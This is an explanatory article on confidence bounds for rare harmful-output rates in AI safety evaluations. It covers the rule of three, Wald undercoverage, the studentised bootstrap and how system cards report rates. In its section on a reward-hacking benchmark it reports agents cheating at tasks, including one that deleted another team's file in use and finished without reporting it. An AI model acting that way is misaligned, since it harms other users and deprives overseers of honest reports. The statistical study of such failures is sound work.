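# Studentised bootstrap confidence bounds for very small harmful-output rates in AI safety evaluations

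## What does a bound on a harmful-output rate claim, and when does it fail?

A studentised bootstrap confidence bound is an upper limit on an unknown average, computed by resampling the observed data many times. In AI safety testing, this average is often a language model's harmful-output rate, the share of its outputs that a judge (a person or a second model) would mark as harmful. Testers cannot inspect every output a model will produce, so in an evaluation they judge a sample of outputs and use the results to limit what the true rate could be. This is hard when failures are rare, because thousands of outputs may contain only a handful of failures or none, and an observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero.

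The harmful-output rate, or failure rate, p is the probability that the judge marks an output as harmful when testers draw that output in a stated way. The definition includes the way of drawing because a model has different failure rates on everyday questions and on prompts that attackers have worked on for weeks, and a bound on one rate does not bound the other. If k of the n tested outputs fail, the natural estimate of p is k/n. The running example is an evaluation of n = 10,000 independent outputs with k failures, where independent means that one output's failure does not change the probability that another fails.

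Small harmful-output rates matter because models answer so many queries. At a million queries a day, a model with a rate of one in a million produces about one harmful output a day, while a model with a rate of one in 10,000 produces about 100. An evaluation of a few hundred outputs would most likely find no failures in either case. McGrath and Burke (2024) make the same point about drug side effects, factory defects and aviation incidents in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*. They argue that in populations of millions, the practical difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 is large, and a useful analysis has to get at least the order of magnitude right.

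### What the 95 percent refers to

An upper confidence bound is a number U, computed from the data, that should lie at or above the harmful-output rate p in a stated share of repeated evaluations. For a 95 percent bound, U may fall below p in the remaining 5 percent of evaluations, and this share is the tail probability α.

The percentage describes the procedure. Imagine a thousand teams that each draw a fresh 10,000 outputs from the same model and apply the same formula. Their counts differ, so their bounds differ, while p stays where it is. If the formula works, about 950 of the teams or more end up with a bound at or above p. No team can tell from its own data whether it is among the unlucky ones, and the 95 percent is not the probability that p lies below the particular number a team has published. (A Bayesian bound does have that meaning, at the price of a prior assumption about p.)

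Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the bound does include the true rate. For yes-or-no outcomes one can compute it without any simulation. Fix a value of p, list every count k for which the formula gives a bound at or above p, and add up the probabilities of those counts:

coverage at p = sum of Pr(k failures) over all k with U(k) ≥ p

McGrath and Burke use the two-sided version of this sum to compare interval formulas. To see how a bound can fail, suppose a tester reports the observed rate k/n as the upper bound. With p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000, the reported bound falls below p whenever k = 0, which has probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. A bound labelled "95 percent" would therefore fall below p in about 37 percent of evaluations. Nobody recommends this rule, but the textbook normal-approximation (Wald) interval also shrinks to a single point at zero when the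 data contain no failures.

An upper bound of 100 percent always covers the true rate, so coverage alone does not make a bound useful. McGrath and Burke therefore require an interval both to reach its stated coverage and to have a margin of error in proportion to the rate p. A margin of five percentage points may be fine for a rate of 10 percent but is useless for a rate of one in a thousand.

Safety questions usually call for a one-sided upper bound. A developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 outputs does not need a lower limit, and the serious mistake is to publish an upper bound that the true rate exceeds. A two-sided 95 percent interval normally allows a 2.5 percent chance of missing the true rate on each side, so its upper end is higher than a one-sided 95 percent bound from the same data. Both are labelled "95 percent", so anyone who compares published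 bounds has to check which kind they are.

Even with a sound formula, a bound may cover the rate in the test and still lie well below the rate in use if the test prompts are milder than the ones real users send, or if the judge misses harmful outputs. Clustering is also a problem, because ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts generally carry less information than 10,000 independent outputs. The running example sets these problems aside, so when a bound fails there, the formula is the cause.

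### Counting failures instead of rates

With independent outputs the number of failures follows the binomial distribution,

Pr(k failures) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs fail. When p is small, a simpler formula does the same job. Let λ = np, the expected number of failures, which is the average count in an evaluation of this size. At p = 1 in 10,000 the running example has λ = 1. Now substitute p = λ/n and let n grow while λ stays fixed. The factor (1 − λ/n)^n approaches e^(−λ). The product n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1), divided by n^k, approaches 1, and so does (1 − λ/n)^(−k). The Poisson distribution remains:

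Pr(k failures) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For n = 10,000 and λ = 1 the two formulas agree to four decimal places. Both give a probability of 0.3679 for no failures, 0.3679 for one, 0.1839 for two, 0.0613 for three and 0.0190 for four or more.

The Poisson formula depends only on λ, not on n and p separately. Ten thousand outputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore produce practically the same distribution of failure counts as a million outputs at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. An evaluator can calculate a bound once, as a number of failures, and then divide it by n to get a rate.

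McGrath and Burke's sample-size calculations show the same scaling. To estimate p to within 40 percent of its own value, the normal formula requires about 24,000 observations at p = 1 in 1,000, about 240,000 at 1 in 10,000 and about 2.4 million at 1 in 100,000. Each of these samples has about 24 expected failures. So whether failures are rare enough to cause statistical trouble depends on λ, the expected number of failures in the sample. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is easy to estimate from ten million independent outputs but very hard to estimate from ten thousand.

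### Zero failures and the rule of three

The simplest case is an evaluation with no failures at all. If the failure rate is p, the probability that all n outputs pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability has dropped to exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

At any higher rate, a clean evaluation would happen less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the running example, the exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) = 0.00029953, and the rule gives 0.0003. Expressed as an expected number of failures, the bound is λ = 3.

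The approximation is still accurate in much smaller samples. In *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, Looney and McCracken describe a dentist who wanted to know whether three electrical dental devices would interfere with a patient's neurostimulator. The stimulator never failed in 70 independent trials, and the dentist asked for a reasonable upper bound on the probability of failure. The exact bound is 0.042, and the Poisson bound and 3/70 are both 0.043. The Wald interval ran from zero to zero, so it gave no useful upper bound.

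The 3 comes from setting α = 0.05. A 99 percent bound uses −ln 0.01, about 4.6, instead. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval uses −ln 0.025, about 3.7. This is why McGrath and Burke report an exact upper limit of 0.0362 after zero events in 100 trials, where the one-sided 95 percent bound would be 0.0295. When k is above zero, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact binomial bound for any count.

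An evaluation with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. After 10,000 outputs without a failure, the upper bound on the harmful-output rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million queries a day, a rate that high would produce 300 harmful outputs a day. To lower the bound to one harmful output a day, a tester would need about three million outputs with no failures.

### Standard error, skewness and resampling

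When an evaluation has produced some failures, most methods start from the estimate k/n and assess how far it is likely to be from p. The usual measure of that distance is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated evaluations. For independent outputs it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to √λ/n when p is small. Since p is unknown, testers substitute the estimate and get roughly √k/n. Four failures in 10,000 outputs give an estimate of 4 in 10,000 with an estimated standard error of 2 in 10,000.

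A standard error measures the typical size of a miss but not its direction. Skewness measures asymmetry. It is the average cube of a variable after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a distribution with a long right tail has positive skewness and a symmetric one has zero. Counts of rare failures have a long right tail. At λ = 1, the count cannot fall more than one below its mean, but it is two or more above the mean in about 8 percent of evaluations.

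A Poisson count with mean λ has skewness 1/√λ. The table gives this skewness for the running example and for traffic of a million queries a day.

| True rate p | Expected failures λ in 10,000 outputs | Chance of observing none | Skewness of the count | Harmful outputs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.58 | 300 |
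| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | effectively zero | 0.10 | 10,000 |

The asymmetry can persist even in a large sample. If an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, its failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has a skewness of about 100. Summing n independent indicators divides the skewness by √n, so the failure count for 10,000 outputs has a skewness of about 1 and is still lopsided.

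The bootstrap estimates such asymmetry by resampling the existing data. Each resample consists of 10,000 random draws, with replacement, from the 10,000 recorded judgements, so some outputs appear more than once and others not at all. The estimate is recomputed for each of several thousand resamples. If the original data contain four failures, about 96 percent of the resamples contain between one and eight. The spread of the recomputed estimates serves as an estimate of the spread across fresh evaluations, which would cost far too much to run. The studentised form of the bootstrap uses the resamples to correct a confidence bound for skewness.

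### A published rate of 0.8 percent

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a small rate of this kind. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats at a task instead of doing it properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored best, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such case, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

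It is harder to tell how many runs the 0.8 percent is based on. Gray Swan publishes the score on the tracker's front page without a number of runs or an interval. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times, but gives no total. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would be exactly one cheating run. The true total is probably larger, because another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 1.1 percent, and no whole number of runs out of 125 gives that figure. Still, the best score may well reflect fewer than ten cheating runs. If 125 independent runs had shown no cheating at all, the rule-of-three bound would be 2.4 percent, three times the published rate.

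Faisal gives no interval for GPT-6.2 Astra but gives one of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent. The interval extends further above the score (3.7 points) than below it (2.9 points), as one would expect from a small count. By contrast, Gray Swan counts 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8 percent, in its public red-teaming contests, where people try to break a model's safeguards. With that many successes, the skewness of the count would be negligible if the attempts were independent.

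The reward-hacking score is also constructed differently from the running example. It is the mean of 25 scenario rates, so a run in a scenario with few variants may weigh more than a run in a scenario with many. The five runs of each variant also share a task. A tester who put 0.8 percent and the total number of runs into a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes could get a bound that is too low.

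## Why are upper bounds from the normal approximation too low for rare failures?

The most common way to turn an estimate and its standard error into a bound relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean with probability 5 percent. A tester who treats the estimate as normal, and its estimated standard error as correct, therefore arrives at the one-sided 95 percent Wald bound:

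U = p̂ + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n and z = 1.645

When failures are rare, 1 − p̂ is almost 1, so multiplying the bound on the rate by n gives about k + 1.645√k failures. For four failures in 10,000 outputs, this is 4 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 7.3, so the bound on the rate is about 7.3 in 10,000.

With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero at any confidence level. The bound is still too low after one failure, when the Wald formula gives 2.6 in 10,000. The rule of three gives 3 in 10,000 after no failures, so a tester who saw one failure and used the Wald formula would report a smaller upper bound on the harmful-output rate than a tester who saw none and used the exact formula.

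The two-sided 95 percent interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and adds a lower end, which is negative for one, two or three failures. At k = 0, the interval shrinks to a single point. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, explicitly adopts this as a convention for samples in which all values are equal, because any true mean other than the observed one would be infinitely many standard errors away.

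### Which tail decides

The studentised mean, or t-ratio, is the distance between the estimate and the true rate, measured in estimated standard errors:

T = (p̂ − p) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald bound falls below p exactly when p̂ + z × (standard error) < p, or equivalently when T < −z. How often the bound is too low therefore depends on the lower tail of T, which consists of evaluations that happened to produce too few failures.

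The upper bound depends on the left tail of T, which is heavier than the normal tail because T divides by a standard error computed from the same count as the estimate. A low count makes both the estimate and the standard error too small, so T becomes a large negative number. A high count makes the standard error too large, which pulls T back towards zero. Right-skewed data therefore produce a left-skewed T, even though the count itself has a short left tail. With three expected failures, for example, the count can never be more than three below its mean, or 1.73 true standard deviations.

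The table shows this calculation for a model with p = 3 in 10,000 in the running example, so λ = 3. The standard error and the bound are in numbers of failures.

| Failures k | Probability | Estimated standard error √k | T | Wald bound | At or above the true value of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0 | −∞ | 0 | no |
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.6 | no |
| 2 | 22.4% | 1.41 | −0.71 | 4.3 | yes |
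| 3 | 22.4% | 1.73 | 0 | 5.8 | yes |
| 4 | 16.8% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 7.3 | yes |
| 5 | 10.1% | 2.24 | 0.89 | 8.7 | yes |
| 6 | 5.0% | 2.45 | 1.22 | 10.0 | yes |
| 7 or more | 3.4% | 2.65 or more | 1.51 or more | 11.4 or more | yes |

T is below −1.645 in about 20 percent of evaluations and above 1.645 in only 1.2 percent, whereas the normal approximation puts 5 percent in each tail. The approximation is therefore badly wrong in both tails, and it more often understates the harmful-output rate than overstates it.

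### The skewness of a yes-or-no outcome

How strong this effect is depends on the skewness of a single failure indicator. Its deviation from the mean is 1 − p when the output fails and −p when it passes. The average cubed deviation is

p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³ = p(1 − p)[(1 − p)² − p²] = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The variance is p(1 − p), and dividing by its 3/2 power gives

skewness of one outcome = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

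This is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is 2.7 at a failure rate of 10 percent and 9.8 at 1 percent. Averaging n independent outcomes divides it by √n:

skewness of the mean = (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)) ≈ 1/√λ

The reliability of the Wald bound therefore depends on λ, not on n alone. Because of the square root, a tester needs four times as many expected failures to halve the skewness.

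### Coverage with a handful of expected failures

Since the Wald bound rises with k, its exact coverage is the Poisson probability of all counts from the smallest one whose bound k + 1.645√k reaches λ. At λ = 5, two failures give a bound of 4.3, which is too low, and three give 5.8. The bound therefore covers the true rate whenever k is at least 3, and

coverage = 1 − e^(−5)(1 + 5 + 12.5) = 0.875

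The same calculation for other values gives the following.

| Expected failures λ | True rate in 10,000 outputs | Smallest k whose bound covers | Coverage of the "95 percent" bound | Share of evaluations with a bound that is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 in 10,000 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 7 | 7 in 10,000 | 4 | 92% | 8% |
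| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 93% | 7% |
| 32 | 32 in 10,000 | 24 | 94% | 6% |

A larger multiplier does little to raise the coverage. Replacing 1.645 with 1.96, as in the upper end of a two-sided interval, does not change the coverage in the first five rows, because the smallest covering count stays the same. At λ = 3, that upper end is below the true rate in 20 percent of evaluations, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. Whatever the multiplier, the bound is zero when k = 0, so its coverage cannot exceed 1 − e^(−λ), the probability of seeing at least one failure. This limit is under 95 percent when fewer than three failures are expected. A 99 percent bound of this form cannot reach its stated coverage with fewer than 4.6 expected failures.

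### Erratic coverage

As the expected number of failures, λ, increases, coverage climbs gradually but drops suddenly at certain values, although the table may suggest a steady rise. When λ passes 2.645, the Wald bound after a single failure is no longer high enough to cover the true rate, and coverage immediately drops from 93 to 74 percent. It then climbs back to about 93 percent until λ reaches 4.33, where the bound after two failures also becomes too low.

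*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the coverage of the two-sided 95 percent normal-approximation interval can drop sharply when the sample grows by one observation. At a true rate of 0.005, coverage rises with the sample size to 94.5 percent at n = 591, then falls to 79.2 percent at n = 592. It recovers to 94.8 percent at n = 953 and falls to 85.2 percent at n = 954, with further drops at n = 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876.

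The drops occur where the expected count, np, is about 3.0, 4.8, 6.4, 7.9 and 9.4, which are the values of k + 1.96√k for k = 1 to 5. As np passes each value, the interval calculated from an observed count of k, which used to contain the true rate, falls below it. At a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000, the first drop would occur near n = 29,600. A tester who enlarged an evaluation past that size would have more data but, for a while, a less reliable interval.

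The problem also occurs at moderate rates, in a milder form. For p = 0.5, Brown and colleagues computed a coverage of 95.1 percent with 17 observations and 91.9 percent with 40. They attribute the errors to skewness and to the fact that counts are lattice data, meaning their values lie on an evenly spaced grid. In a two-sided interval, the grid causes more of the error, because skewness makes one end miss too often and the other too rarely, and these two errors partly cancel. A tester who wants only an upper limit on harmful outputs uses a one-sided bound, which has no second end to offset the error, so skewness can be the larger source.

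### How many expected failures are enough?

Statistics textbooks usually attach a condition to the Wald interval. In 11 popular texts, Brown and colleagues found conditions such as np and n(1 − p) both being at least 5, or both being at least 10. They proved that these conditions do not guarantee the stated coverage, even in arbitrarily large samples. In the large-sample limit, the worst-case coverage of the two-sided 95 percent interval is at most 87.5 percent if np only has to be at least 5, 91.3 percent if the threshold is 7, and 92.6 percent if it is 10.

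A tester could not check such a condition, because p is unknown. Some of the texts use the observed count instead, so the rule becomes "at least five failures". Brown and colleagues reject this too. Coverage is an average over all the data sets an evaluation might produce, including those with four failures or none, so the rule's coverage is undefined until the tester also decides what to report in those cases.

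A stricter rule takes skewness into account directly. Owen cites a recommendation that Boos and Hughes-Oliver (2000) based on simulations: for a nominal 95 percent interval to have a two-sided coverage of at least 94 percent, the sample size should satisfy

n ≥ (5.66 × skewness)²

Their rule applies to intervals based on Student's t distribution, which are practically identical to normal ones at these sample sizes. For a rare failure the squared skewness is close to 1/p, so the rule becomes n ≥ 32/p, or λ ≥ 32. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, this requires 320,000 outputs. At the 0.8 percent cheating rate that Gray Swan published for GPT-6.2 Astra, it requires 4,000 independent runs. Owen also mentions online-commerce data so skewed that the rule required at least 114,000 observations, which corresponds to a skewness of about 60. A harmful output that occurs once in 10,000 draws has a skewness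 of about 100.

However, two-sided coverage can be nearly right when too many misses at one end of the interval are offset by too few at the other. At λ = 32 the exact two-sided coverage is 94.8 percent, comfortably within the rule's target, but the upper end lies below the true rate in 4.1 percent of evaluations and the lower end lies above it in 1.2 percent. Each end should miss in 2.5 percent.

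Making each end of the interval accurate requires far more data. Owen reports a standard from Hesterberg (2015) under which each one-sided miss rate must lie within 0.25 percentage points of 2.5 percent. For exponentially distributed data, which have a skewness of 2, this requires at least 4,815 observations, while the Boos and Hughes-Oliver rule requires 128. If the requirement grows with the square of the skewness, as the main part of the error suggests, an evaluation of rare failures would need roughly 1,200 expected failures, or 12 million outputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. This is only a rough extrapolation from smooth data to counts, but few safety evaluations have nearly that many outputs.

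### The case for normal intervals in language model evaluation

The standard argument for using the normal approximation in this field comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, of Anthropic, was responding to the habit of publishing benchmark scores with no measure of uncertainty. He proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined population of questions, so that the score estimates an underlying skill. Evaluators can then use the central limit theorem to compute a standard error and report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the Wald interval.

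Miller described the bootstrap as common practice for computing standard errors, but considered it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, because the central limit theorem applies whenever scores have finite variance and there are many questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that now packages his methods for routine use. It also reports a reanalysis of a public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring leaderboard positions were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

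The argument is sound for the benchmarks Miller had in mind. In one of his invented examples, a model scores 65.5 percent on 5,000 mathematics questions. It gets about 1,725 of them wrong, and the skewness of its average score is below 0.01, so a bootstrap would add almost nothing.

Rare failures meet the same two conditions, since a failure indicator has finite variance and 10,000 outputs is a large sample, but the interval is still unreliable. The central limit theorem describes what happens when p stays fixed and n grows. An evaluator of a safe model has a fixed n and a p that may be arbitrarily close to zero, and Brown and colleagues point out that for any fixed n, the coverage of the Wald interval tends to zero as p does. Miller concludes from a power analysis that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, which is reasonable for detecting a gap of three percentage points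 between two models. At a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000, however, an evaluation of that size would produce 0.1 failures on average, and the Wald bound would cover the true rate in under 10 percent of evaluations.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) directly challenged Miller in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, where CLT stands for the central limit theorem. They focus on small benchmarks, such as sets of a few dozen expensive, expert-written questions. To test interval methods against known success rates, they drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets of N independent questions at each of N = 3, 10, 30 and 100, or 80,000 data sets in total. They then computed two-sided intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80 and 99.5 percent and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

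In the smaller samples, Wald and bootstrap intervals both contained the true value much less often than the stated level, though every method's coverage approached that level as N grew. The Wald and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval had close to the stated coverage even at small N. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against normal intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

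In the experiment, Bowyer and colleagues resampled each data set 10,000 times and took quantiles of the resampled success rates. This is the percentile bootstrap, which never divides by a standard error and so does not use the distribution of T. They did not test the studentised bootstrap, so the percentile bootstrap's poor coverage leaves open how well a bootstrap that corrects for the skewness of T would do.

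The experiment also provides little evidence about rare failures. Of 100 rates drawn uniformly, on average only one is below 1 percent, and the chance that any is below 1 in 10,000 is about 1 percent. Most of the simulated models fail often, so the results mainly show the errors that occur when n is small. Bowyer and colleagues accordingly set their threshold as a number of questions, and they accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of examples. An evaluation of 10,000 outputs is well above that threshold, but with one expected failure its Wald bound is still too low 37 percent of the time.

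### What the laboratories report

Published error bars are often narrower than a 95 percent interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts from AI developers and found that most error bars showed one standard error on each side, which under the normal approximation contains the true value only about 68 percent of the time. Many had no clear label. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a multi-agent mathematics system, while the evaluation group METR was the only one Arawjo found using 95 percent intervals. The upper end of a one-standard-error bar is even less reliable when failures are rare. If five failures are expected and k are observed, the upper end, k + √k, is below the true value in 27 percent of evaluations, compared with the 16 percent predicted by the normal approximation.

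System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain many rates close to zero or 100 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives symmetric margins. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90 percent of harmful requests related to child safety, with a margin of ± 0.15 percentage points. The failure rate is therefore 0.10 percent, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25 percent, even though a proportion cannot be negative.

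The table's caption does not define the margin, but one can narrow it down. By the usual formula, the standard error of a failure rate is never larger than the rate itself: the two are equal when there is one failure, and the standard error is the smaller with more. A margin of 0.15 around a rate of 0.10 must therefore be wider than one standard error, and it may well be a normal 95 percent interval. (Anthropic's practice in this table would then be better than the pattern Arawjo describes.)

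The same card gives no margin for perfect scores. The older Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01 ± 0.01 percent of benign requests that touch on sensitive subjects, while Fable 5.1 refused 0 percent. The Wald formula likewise gives a margin of zero at k = 0, and a reader might wrongly take the second result to be exact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also appeals to a "margin of error" when it compares election-integrity results with those of an earlier model.

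OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, labels some of its intervals more clearly. It gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's training to refuse, but the accompanying text does not name the method. Other results in the card are percentages without intervals. In simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra took destructive actions in 0.0 percent of cases and weakened security in 0.0 percent.

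In one test, the model could have attacked parts of the testing system but never did. OpenAI warns that this observed rate of zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real-world settings. The warning is about how far the result applies to other situations, which is a separate problem from chance. The table of workplace results does not give the number of runs behind each zero, so readers cannot apply the rule of three.

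## How does the studentised bootstrap work, and what is second-order accuracy?

The Wald bound uses the normal multiplier, 1.645, although the t-ratio T of right-skewed data has a longer left tail than a normal variable. The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, keeps the estimate and its standard error but computes the multiplier from the data. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, trace the idea to a 1979 paper by Efron, who introduced the bootstrap. Poor numerical results made the method unpopular until theoretical work in the 1980s revived interest.

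### The algorithm

The data are n recorded values x₁, …, xₙ. They can be zeros and ones, as in the running example, or any other numbers whose true mean μ the tester wants to bound.

1. Compute the mean x̄ and the standard deviation s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n). The estimated standard error is s/√n.
2. Draw n values from the data at random, with replacement.
3. Compute the mean x̄\* and standard deviation s\* of this resample, and from them T\* = √n(x̄\* − x̄)/s\*.
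4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the values of T\* and find the quantile t\*, below which a share α of them lie.
6. Report the upper bound U = x̄ − t\* × s/√n.

The resamples are drawn from the original data set, so the true mean of their population is known to be x̄. T\* therefore measures how far a resample's mean is from the true mean, in estimated standard errors, just as T does for a real evaluation. The method assumes that T\* and T have roughly the same distribution.

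The upper bound uses the lower quantile. To see why, suppose a tester knew the exact 5 percent quantile t of T. Then T would be at least t in 95 percent of evaluations, and

(x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) ≥ t is the same statement as μ ≤ x̄ − t × s/√n

Since t is negative, subtracting it raises the bound above x̄. Setting t = −1.645 gives the Wald bound. A lower bound for μ uses the upper quantile of T in the same way. Together, the two one-sided 95 percent bounds make a two-sided 90 percent interval.

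### An example with five values

Suppose five runs of an AI agent take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16 and the standard error is √2 ≈ 1.41. Five values have only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered resamples, so we can list them all instead of drawing at random.

The resample 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 has a mean of 2.2 and a standard error of 0.335, which gives T\* = −1.8/0.335 = −5.38. The resample 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 has a mean of 6.8, which is further from 4, but its standard error is 1.775, so T\* is 2.8/1.775 = 1.58. These two values of T\* are the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the full list. The studentised interval therefore runs from 4 − 1.58 × 1.41 = 1.8 to 4 + 5.38 × 1.41 = 11.6 minutes. It extends more than three times as far above the mean as below it. The normal interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3 minutes.

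Every resample in the lowest 5 percent contains only the values 1, 2 and 3. These resamples are like an experiment that happened to include no long runs and so underestimated both the mean and the standard error. A tester cannot rule out that the real experiment was like this, so the upper limit has to be many standard errors above the estimate.

### Why each resample needs its own standard error

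Simpler bootstraps use the resampled means without dividing them by s\*. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) describes the basic bootstrap, which subtracts the quantiles of x̄\* − x̄ from x̄. In the example, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the resampled means are 2.0 and 6.6, which are 2.0 below and 2.6 above the original mean. Subtracting reverses these distances, so the interval is 1.4 to 6.0. It extends further below the mean than above it, which is the wrong direction for right-skewed data.

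The percentile bootstrap, which Bowyer and colleagues tested on small benchmarks, uses 2.0 to 6.6 directly as the interval. This interval is skewed in the right direction, but usually not by enough.

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) also reports quantiles of the resampled means, but adjusts which ones. For an upper limit it replaces the 95th percentile with the percentile

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

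where Φ is the normal distribution function and z = 1.645. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile that matches the share of resampled means below x̄. The acceleration a describes how quickly the standard error grows with the true mean, and for a sample mean it equals the sample skewness divided by 6√n. In the example z₀ is 0.08 (with ties counted as half) and a is 0.085, so BCa uses the 98.2nd percentile instead of the 95th.

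| Method | 90 percent interval, minutes | Distance below the mean | Distance above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 to 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Basic bootstrap | 1.4 to 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.0 to 6.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| BCa | 2.2 to 7.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 1.8 to 11.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 |

We cannot tell from five values which interval is best, because nobody knows the distribution they came from. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an example where the correct interval is known. The estimate follows a gamma distribution with shape 9, as the mean of nine exponential waiting times does. The correct 90 percent interval extends from 1.13 standard errors below the estimate to 2.75 above it, while the percentile interval extends from 1.43 below to 1.81 above. The gamma distribution implies that the upper limit is too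 low in 11.5 percent of samples for the percentile interval and 13.4 percent for the normal interval, instead of the intended 5 percent.

BCa and the studentised bootstrap can both come close to an exact interval. DiCiccio and Efron's example is the correlation between two measurements on 20 HIV-positive patients. They assume the data are normal, so an exact 90 percent interval exists, which is 0.47 to 0.86. BCa matches it to two decimals, the studentised bootstrap gives 0.45 to 0.87, and the normal interval is 0.55 to 0.90.

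In very small samples without such an assumption, the two methods fail in different ways. Owen tested them on samples of 2 to 20 observations from a range of distributions. BCa intervals were short, but in many cases they covered the true mean far less often than stated. Studentised intervals came much closer to the stated coverage, but they were long and varied greatly in length. DiCiccio and Efron also warn that the studentised method can be numerically unstable and produce very long intervals.

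### How many resamples?

The quantile t\* is an estimate, because it comes from a finite number of random resamples. Delaigle, Hall and Jin (2010), in *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, recommend at least 100/α resamples, a rule they found adequate in their simulations. That is 2,000 resamples for a 95 percent bound, 10,000 for a 99 percent bound and 100,000 for a 99.9 percent bound.

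With 100/α resamples, about 100 values of T\* lie beyond the quantile. That count varies by about 10 between runs of the program, so the tail probability is typically off by a tenth of its value, for example 4.5 or 5.5 percent instead of 5. Too few resamples can also make the interval longer, as Hall (1986) found in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*. More resamples reduce only this simulation noise and add no information about outputs that the tester never sampled.

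For a mean, each resample takes little computation because s\* has a simple formula. For a statistic without one, a tester would have to estimate each s\* by drawing further resamples from that resample. With 2,000 resamples and 200 inner draws from each, the inner draws alone would require calculating the statistic 400,000 times. He et al. show that very few inner draws, such as five, are enough to keep the method's higher accuracy, which reduces the total to about 12,000 calculations, including the 2,000 outer ones.

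### The correction for skewness

An Edgeworth expansion explains why the studentised bootstrap improves on the normal approximation. It starts from the normal distribution and adds correction terms that shrink with powers of 1/√n. If γ is the skewness of a single observation and φ the normal density, the expansion of T with one correction term is

P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + (γ/√n)(2x² + 1)φ(x)/6

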